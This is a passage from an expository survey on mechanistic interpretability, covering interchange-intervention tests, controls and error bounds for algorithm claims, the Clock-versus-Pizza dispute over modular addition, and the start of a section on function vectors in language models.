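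Another experiment is more worrying if you want to know which algorithm a network uses. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether the first or last pair matches, and combines the results with "and". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build one algorithm or the other into a network, then searched the network for both. The table shows approximate IIA at the second layer, where the training had placed the variables.

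| Algorithm built into the network | That algorithm, rotation | The rival, rotation | Either algorithm, reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands" joined by "or" | 1.00 | 0.75 | Nearly 1.00 |
| A match and an "or" joined by "and" | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The right algorithm scores clearly higher than its rival with rotations, but the two score about the same with the reversible network. The rival's scores also show that middling results can mislead. Half of the exchanges should have changed the answer, so exchanges with no effect would score about 0.5, and a network built to use one algorithm can score 0.75 for another.

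Sutter and colleagues call the choice between these maps the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for. Researchers have not agreed on a limit between these extremes. People who used probes had a similar argument some years earlier, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring a probe's complexity, but never settled on one.

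Rotations do miss some variables, at least in small networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that had learned to repeat a series of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lie along the same line, and no rotation can give them separate coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, so rotations are a reasonable place to start, though researchers have mostly looked with methods that assume linear encoding.

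### Many explanations for one tiny network

Competing explanations can pass even when the map is not a neural network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The paper looked for explanations of this network in two ways.

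In the first search, they tested every subnetwork by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that agreed with the gates feeding into it. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

In the second search, they started with an algorithm. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". For two such formulas, they tried every way of assigning the intermediate values to groups of units. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula. They counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth might use, so testing all of them could have produced more.

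As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

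Some of these explanations may be compatible. The researchers count the same algorithm in two places as a conflict, but both locations would be right if a network computed a value in one layer and passed it to the next. Two different formulas are harder to reconcile. The tasks also allow many explanations because two bits have only four combinations. Apart from some random noise, there are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs for an exchange, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

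Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. The rule is also questionable when an entirely different algorithm needs only one more unit.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem in 1988 and 1992, respectively. They argued that, on a simple definition of implementing a computation, practically any physical system implements any computation. Suppose the definition only requires a system's states to match the program's states in the right order. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If we label the first with the program's first state, the next with its second, and so on until the program ends, then the rock has run the program by that definition.

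David Chalmers replied that the definition should require more structure. A program's state has several components, and each should correspond to a separate part of the system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do. The labels on the rock don't meet these requirements because each one applies to the whole rock, so nothing in the rock corresponds to changing one variable while the others stay the same.

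An exchange test is a practical way to check what Chalmers asked for. But the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that passing the test isn't enough if we are free to choose the parts. In their proof, each variable has its own coordinate and every exchange has the right effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. It applies to fewer systems, though, because it excludes rocks, which don't do the task, and networks that fail to keep their inputs apart.

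### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard largely accept this result. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the exchanges work, because such a map gives people a way to control the network. They add that such a claim may explain very little, but that it is a good explanation if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

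Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. One explanation is that the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. If so, the same method should work for shapes and arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or applied only to a narrow set of cases. They also cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as changing the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers.

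This answer works well for one of the language-model results. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. On the untrained 410M model, even a flexible map failed. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names, while the trained model represents name order in a way that carries over to new names.

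It deals less well with the smaller networks, where a random list of numbers represents each object, so almost all the test objects were new to the map. The flexible maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network and fitted both algorithms in the table above. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that maps of this kind proved strikingly hard to learn, which is true for the algorithm that copies the first object but not for most of the others that Sutter and colleagues tried.

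Testing on new inputs also can't show which of two algorithms a network implements if both compute the same function. The two might lead to different predictions about further training or damage to the network, but Sutter and colleagues did not test this. Testing predictions on new inputs is therefore a good way to catch a map that has memorised examples, but researchers need other controls to reliably catch one that has learned to do the task in general.

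### Controls on the map and the algorithm

| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network | The map does the task itself |
| Start with the simplest map and add complexity gradually | A flexible map creates the variable |
| Test on inputs of a new kind | The map has memorised its training examples |
| Search equally hard for rival algorithms | Any algorithm would have passed |
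| Try the method on networks with a known algorithm | The method can't recognise the right algorithm |
| Put error bounds on the score | The score is due to luck or to stopping at a good moment |

The untrained copy should have the same design as the original network, and its map should get the same amount of training. The trained network's score should be judged against the untrained copy's. If the untrained copy reaches 80%, a score of 85% on the trained network is poor evidence. A trained network that can't do the task is also a useful comparison.

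Researchers should not stop the control too soon. In one run on an untrained Pythia model, the map barely improved for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly. Someone who stopped early would have concluded that the untrained model didn't fit the algorithm. The same problem affects the main test. One of five 410M models had learned the task but scored poorly even with a flexible map, which Sutter and colleagues think was because the map hadn't been trained enough.

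For the second control, researchers can try single units, then rotations, then small reversible networks, and report the IIA for each. They should also report how many coordinates they exchange, since exchanging more tends to raise the score. The trend during training is also informative. In the 410M model, simpler maps began to work as the model learned the task, as we would expect if training had put the variable there. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations may also have done part of the task, since they sometimes gave an IIA above the model's own accuracy.

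The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in some way that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as names, currency or notation. Keeping sentences from appearing in both sets isn't enough. The main experiments on the Pythia models kept the sentences separate, but the same names appeared in both sets, and the untrained models scored 100%.

Researchers should test rival algorithms with the same layers, number of coordinates, kind of map and amount of training as the favoured algorithm. At least one rival should reach the same answers through different intermediate values. Researchers should publish the scores for all of them, because a score of 95% is much weaker evidence for the favoured algorithm if a rival gets 93%.

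### Networks with a known algorithm

A method for identifying algorithms should work on networks whose algorithm we already know, such as those produced by interchange intervention training. Sutter and colleagues searched such networks for two rival algorithms, and the method worked using rotations but not using a reversible network.

Researchers can also write a program and compile it into a network's weights without training. The compiler Tracr does this for transformers, using programs written in RASP, a small language of operations that transformers can perform.

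*Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language, Cajal, and proves that its programs compile correctly. Cajal represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). A function from one truth value to another becomes a 2 × 2 table of weights, so "not" becomes the table that swaps the two numbers. Programmers can also connect compiled parts to parts that learn. In one task, a network must return an image of a handwritten 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. The programmer writes the "if … then … else", and training supplies the part that recognises a 1 and the part that redraws the digit.

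The proof concerns the results of programs, so it doesn't automatically settle which intermediate values a network contains. For example, applying "not" twice gives back the original value, and multiplying the two tables of weights gives a single table that leaves its input unchanged. Anyone who uses a compiled network to test a method for finding intermediate values has to keep the steps in separate layers.

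The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) learns from examples, but its design makes the result easy to read as a program. It keeps a list of separate numbers and appends each new result to it, whereas an ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to one shared vector, where different pieces of information overlap. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP normally takes two numbers from the list and calculates a third. Early in training, the model uses weighted mixtures of the possible positions and numbers, and it gradually shifts to all-or-nothing choices.

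After training, Zhang and colleagues check whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as copying from a fixed distance back or picking the largest recent value. They fit a formula to each MLP and assemble the pieces into a Python program. In one case, this recovered the rule that the output is the XOR of the last two bits.

The program is less certain here than in a compiled network, because the researchers infer it from the network's behaviour. Some attention heads matched neither pattern, and the researchers judged that these didn't affect the result. But different restrictions on the network led to different programs for the same task, so researchers could train two networks with different restrictions and check whether an exchange test identifies the right algorithm for each.

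Success on these networks is necessary but not sufficient, because their parts are much more cleanly separated than those of an ordinary language model. A method that works on them may still fail where information overlaps.

### Error bounds on the score

An IIA is an estimate from a sample of exchanges. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives ways to calculate how far it may be from the true value. If researchers fix the number of exchanges n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

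√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), limiting the error to five percentage points requires 738 exchanges, and limiting it to one point requires about 18,400.

These bounds don't hold if researchers look at the score repeatedly and stop when they like it. One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points so that the bounds hold at all of them at once. After 2,000 exchanges, this widens the margin from about 3 points to about 7.

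Another method often gives much narrower bounds, particularly when the results vary little. Researchers imagine a gambler who bets against a particular value for the true score. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying the original stake by twenty. Researchers can therefore reject any value for which the bets would have multiplied the stake that much. In tests on GPT-2, this method reduced the margin from about 7 points to half a point.

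When researchers search through many candidates, the best score is likely to be partly luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Searching for failures also distorts the average, but researchers can correct for this by giving less weight to the kinds of exchange they chose more often than planned.

A bound applies only to the mix of exchanges that researchers sampled. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of those units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the two gave the same answer in about 98% of cases. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in 56%. Researchers who report either figure should therefore state how they chose the exchanges.

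Narrow bounds also don't show that an explanation is the right one. Asiaee changed the prompt in the task with two names, then restored the normal activations of different groups of attention heads in GPT-2. A group of three heads recovered about 96% of the normal behaviour, and a group of 13 about 97%. The lower bounds for both were above 95%, so each group is nearly sufficient, but this doesn't show that either group is the mechanism. The same method would have given narrow bounds around the perfect scores of the untrained Pythia models.

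## Deciding which algorithm a network uses: the case of modular addition

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about which algorithm small networks use to add numbers modulo a prime. The networks in dispute all answer correctly, and researchers can test them on every possible input and inspect every weight. Even so, later studies have revised the conclusions of earlier ones several times, partly because researchers examined different points in the network and partly because they meant different things by "the same algorithm".

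### Adding angles

In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, described how a transformer with one layer adds modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that it places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

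1. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles.

With a single circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours, which score 0.998. But numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores well on every circle. This network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

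The evidence came partly from a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's representations of the 113 numbers consisted almost entirely of six frequencies, and later layers used five of them. A network can contain periodic patterns without using them, so Nanda and colleagues also examined the weights that turn the activity of the MLP's neurons into scores. Through these weights, only ten directions in the activity significantly affected the scores, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the neurons' activity matched the sine or cosine of the summed angle, with 93 to 98% of the variance explained. Most neurons (433 of 512) also fitted a formula with a single frequency.

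Ablations provided the strongest evidence. Loss is low when a network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (about 4.73).

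This is strong evidence about what the MLP produces, but weaker evidence about how the network carries out the second step, because the researchers did not work out how the neurons multiply sines and cosines.

### From memorising to generalising

The network answered all its training questions correctly early on, but it needed about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to do well on the others. This is the grokking that Song and Ye saw in networks that divide. To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to calculate at any stage of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies that the network ends up using remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those five are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so a network that relies on memorisation should have a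 low excluded loss.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell; restricted loss and loss on unseen questions stayed high | The network stored answers and did not use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall; training loss and loss on unseen questions stayed flat | The network gradually came to rely on the circles |
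| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Loss on unseen questions dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply | The network lost its stored answers |

The network had therefore largely developed the general method before its answers to unseen questions improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that interferes with the general method until the two are about equally strong.

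Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than the stored answers need, so weight decay favours them. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar rule did not grok, and weaker weight decay made the delay longer. With enough training data, there was no delay.

Researchers can define these measures only after training, when they know which frequencies the network ended up using. The measures also group all other frequencies together, so researchers could mistake a second general method that uses some of them for memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only one family of generalising circuits and one family of memorising circuits matter for the loss in modular addition.

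### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can use another method. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, which can weight inputs differently. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always got equal weight. They concluded that Model B adds angles, as one does when reading a clock. They called this method Clock and Model A's method Pizza.

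Both methods begin by placing the numbers on circles. Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, whereas Pizza only averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from which "slice" of the pizza the midpoint is in. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends only on the difference between the numbers. The line gives half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

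The two methods give a possible answer c different scores, or logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For a circle with frequency 1, w = 2π/59. The sums 25 + 26 and 40 + 11 are both 51, but 25 and 26 are 1 step apart on the circle, while 40 and 11 are 29 steps apart, almost on opposite sides.

| Sum | Clock's score for 51 | Clock's lead over 50 and 52 | Pizza's score for 51 | Pizza's lead over 50 and 52 |
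|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 26 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.999 | 0.0057 |
| 40 + 11 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.027 | 0.00015 |

Pizza's score for the right answer shrinks to about 0.027 of its maximum because the midpoint of 40 and 11 is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. A tiny error elsewhere in the network could then change the answer. Using several circles helps because the score shrinks by different amounts on different circles. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and for numbers 29 apart, their scores shrink to about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 of the maximum.

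Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle at a time. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of all questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For each of Model A's three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula is wrong for Model A but still explains this much because the two formulas share a factor.

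### Two measures and their limits

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score Q for an answer c responds to small changes in the embeddings E<sub>a</sub> and E<sub>b</sub>, the vectors that represent the two numbers:

s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E<sub>a</sub>, ∂Q/∂E<sub>b</sub>)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the average covers 100 random choices of a, b and c. Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either has the same effect, and s is 1. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

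Distance irrelevance is based on the score that the network gives the right answer:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread means standard deviation. q is 0 if the difference completely determines the score and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The researchers regard values below 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher values as typical of Clock.

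Model A's gradient symmetricity is weaker evidence than it looks. Equal attention adds the two embeddings together before the MLP, apart from one connection that carries the second number forward separately, so almost any method the network learned would have nearly symmetric gradients. Distance irrelevance is more informative, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as decisive for Pizza when the two measures conflict.

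The researchers also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Mostly fixed attention led to Pizza and mostly ordinary attention to Clock, and the change from one to the other was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become Clocks. After several attempts, the researchers found a network 1,024 units wide with fully ordinary attention that counted as Pizza on both measures (0.995 and 0.156). In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and later faded. Such a network may use two general methods in turn, which the division of training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup does not allow for.

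These comparisons leave out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of deeper networks. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by the pattern of its scores, because several different circuits could produce the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This is reasonable, but two networks could then both count as Pizza while computing that pattern in different ways.

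### How the neurons double the angle

In December 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out what the MLP does in networks with fixed attention. Each neuron has a main frequency k and responds most strongly at a particular angle, called its phase φ. Its effect on the scores has twice that phase. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

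∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn, and k here includes the factor 2π/59. Each neuron's contribution is like one thin rectangle in the area under a curve. In the network studied most closely, the sum over the neurons differed from the integral by only 3 to 5%. This explains how simple ReLU units turn half the angle of the sum into the whole angle, which was the missing step for Pizza.

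Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted the network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. But when they considered only the part of the MLP that computes absolute values, the order reversed, with 0.99 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

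−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

For 40 + 11 on the circle with frequency 1, cos(k(a − b)) is −0.999, so this term raises the score of the right answer where Pizza's own score is almost zero. For 25 + 26, it lowers the score slightly. This makes the scores more even, so a network that averages points can produce scores like Clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had also seen circles with doubled frequencies, which they called "accompanying pizzas". Removing these from Model A lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%, so they thought the accompanying pizzas mattered little by the end of training. The two results are compatible, since a term can change the scores a lot without changing which answer comes first. Zhong and colleagues' best evidence for the Pizza formula also came from single circles, and isolating a circle removes its accompanying pizza. The networks may differ too, because Yip and colleagues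 used much weaker weight decay (0.01 instead of 2), which might preserve more of the second frequency.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, as the account requires, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons.

### A scheme like the Chinese Remainder Theorem

By 2025, researchers had described two methods, possible hybrids of them, and many networks that fitted neither. In May of that year, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are all versions of one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder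 of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

A prime such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so the researchers use approximate groups. On the circle with frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. Neurons with that frequency might therefore support 37, 44, 51, 58 and 6 as answers to 40 + 11. On the circle with frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and neurons might support 11, 31, 51, 12 and 32. Only 51 is in both groups. Real neurons respond to wider groups, so a network needs more than two frequencies to single out the answer reliably.

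McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for at least an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score when n = 59, and eight are enough when n = 5,900. When the researchers trained Clock-type, Pizza-type and simpler networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus. In the first layer of every design, the input to most neurons was close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. In networks made only of MLP layers, the researchers could replace every neuron with such a formula and keep full accuracy.

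The comparison with the theorem is rather loose. When the modulus was 66, networks preferred frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups, as in the theorem. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that give approximate groups, and one exact remainder isn't enough to identify the answer. For a prime modulus, the scheme amounts to combining several periodic clues and choosing the answer that fits them all. Nanda and colleagues had already described this as waves that reinforce one another at the right answer. The newer work mainly adds evidence that their description holds across many network designs, depths and moduli.

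### The same disc in both networks

At that point, McCracken and colleagues still accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different ways of carrying out the scheme. In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and nearly the same representations.

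They downloaded the original Pizza and Clock networks and looked at the inputs to the MLP's neurons, grouping the neurons by frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed a filled disc, in which a pair's distance from the centre depends on the difference between its two numbers, as Pizza predicts. If attention had already added the angles in the Clock network, its inputs would have formed a circle, with 25 + 26 and 40 + 11 at the same point. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each network. Neurons in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle for the neuron's frequency.

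A theorem explains why a circle is unlikely. It assumes that the input to each neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b. The group of neurons then forms a disc if the two waves always have the same phase, or a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the two angles separate, if the phases are independent. Neither case can produce a circle, because that requires multiplying the two waves, which the assumption rules out. The conclusion therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the assumption.

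Across hundreds of networks, they mostly do. The researchers compared the distributions of phases using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 from networks that pass the two embeddings to the MLP side by side, which do produce a torus.

The two kinds of network still differ in some ways. In networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also receive a term that depends on the sum a + b, so attention does some of the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both of the older measures for every combination of a, b and c. The two kinds of network overlapped, and neither measure always distinguished them. The distance between them was about 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. The researchers conclude that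 the two are very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.78.

### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is partly about facts. Zhong and colleagues thought that attention does the multiplication in a Clock network, and the disc is good evidence that it mostly doesn't. This counts less against Nanda and colleagues' original account of adding angles, because they assigned the multiplication to attention and the MLP together, and their best evidence came from the MLP's output. They also fitted their formulas to neurons after the ReLU, while the later researchers examined its inputs. A ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into something that contains their product, so both descriptions can be right.

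The rest of the dispute is about how finely to tell algorithms apart. McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier papers used "algorithm" for what the circuit for a single frequency does, while they use it for the strategy of the whole network. The original Pizza and Clock networks are the same by some standards and different by others:

| What has to match | Do the two networks match? |
|---|---|
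| The answers | Yes |
| The overall strategy of combining clues from several frequencies | Yes |
| The shape of the representation just before the MLP | Yes, both have a disc |
| How far the scores depend on the difference between the numbers | No |

If an algorithm is a set of steps with intermediate values, whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on which values count. If the only one is the position of the sum on each circle, both networks use the same algorithm. If the midpoint's distance from the centre also counts, a pure Clock and a pure Pizza use different algorithms.

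An interchange intervention could measure this difference, but only if researchers look at the scores. Suppose they take the MLP's output for one frequency during 40 + 11 and put it into a run on 25 + 26. Both sums are 51, so a pure Clock's scores should stay the same. In a pure Pizza, if the frequency is 1, that circle's score for 51 should fall from 0.999 to 0.027. The other circles would probably still give 51 the highest total score. IIA depends only on final answers, so it could be 100% for both algorithms.

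The best level of detail depends on what someone wants to predict. The overall strategy is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger modulus, but predicting which sums will fail first under noise or damage requires knowing how the scores depend on the difference. Two networks can share a strategy more easily than a circuit, so a claim that they use "the same algorithm" is hard to assess unless it specifies the level.

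Some apparent differences between algorithms come from how researchers analyze the network. Earlier work suggested that networks multiply modulo a prime by a less interpretable method than the one they use to add, because a Fourier transform found many frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) attributes the many frequencies to the choice of transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network seems to add exponents on circles.

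### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (March 2026) proposed a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

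Nobody can examine every such network, so the method uses a sample:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter or remove some of those parts to make variants, which should still have the same interpretation.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
4. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network.
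5. Repeat this n times and count the cases, s, in which the variant is at least as close.

The result, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|. Each round includes one comparison for each network, so s/n lies between 0 and 2. If the two networks are as similar to each other as to their own variants, each variant should win about half the time, which gives a congruity of about 1. If the variants always win, congruity is 0. But congruity is also 1 if one network's variants always win and the other's always lose, so it is safer to report the two counts separately.

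Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built them into transformers. Four of the programs sort the list and the other two count. Across 100 variants of each program, congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

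They then compared language models on indirect object identification, the two-name task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

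A third experiment tested whether GPT-2 predicts some words the same way it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for words in general and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows what the score should be and the baseline is well above zero.

The method saves researchers from describing the algorithm, but they still need to know which parts of the network matter. For the task with two names, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other people had already found. They also proved upper and lower bounds that relate the similarity of activations to the equivalence of interpretations, under four main assumptions:

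- A small change in a circuit causes only a proportionate change in the activations used for the comparison.
- The outputs of the two networks differ by no more than a fixed amount.
- A fixed set of observable components determines how different two implementations are.
- The activations being compared contain enough information to recover those components approximately.

The upper bound is loose when the same interpretation can be implemented in very different ways. The linear comparison could also miss a similarity that only a more complicated transformation would reveal.

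None of the three experiments involved modular addition, and applying the method to it would not by itself settle the argument about Clock and Pizza. Sun and Toneva count the sorting programs as four interpretations, although they all follow one broad strategy, and a congruity of 0.43 is consistent with either description. They also argue that equivalence makes sense only at a chosen level of abstraction. If any translation between circuit and algorithm were allowed, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, almost every network that does a task would implement every algorithm for it. Researchers who compared Clock and Pizza networks this way would first have to decide whether the distance between the midpoint and the centre is part of the algorithm.

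## Testing whether an internal state selects a procedure

A network trained only to add modulo 59 has one task, so it needs no internal state to select a procedure. A language model can translate, form plurals or name capital cities, depending on the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it will usually answer "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Something in its activations must differ between this task and the others. Researchers have found compact states that seem to make a model perform such tasks, but it is harder to tell whether those states contain any of the procedure's steps.

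### Transplanting a state and damaging it

In the transplant test, researchers record a state while a network does one task and insert it into runs on other inputs. If the state carries or selects the procedure, the network should perform that task on the new inputs. For example, a state recorded while the network gives the opposites of "hot" and "big" should make it answer "slow" when the new prompt contains only "fast". This is an interchange intervention in which the exchanged value is the task.

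The shared-machinery test damages parts of the network and checks which tasks fail. If a calculator's multiplication key breaks, only multiplication stops working, but if its display breaks, every operation becomes useless. Similarly, damaging the state that selects one task should impair only that task, while damaging machinery that many tasks use should impair many of them. Researchers need both results, because losing only one task might mean the damaged part was the routine itself, and losing many might mean the damage disrupted the network in general.

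### How to find a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples in a prompt to the place where the model answers. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task t, and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā<sub>t</sub>.
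2. Make new prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer match their questions.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with ā<sub>t</sub>. The head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.
4. Do this for every head, and average the effects over many tasks and prompts.
5. Pick the heads with the largest effects. The function vector v<sub>t</sub> is the sum of their average outputs on task t.

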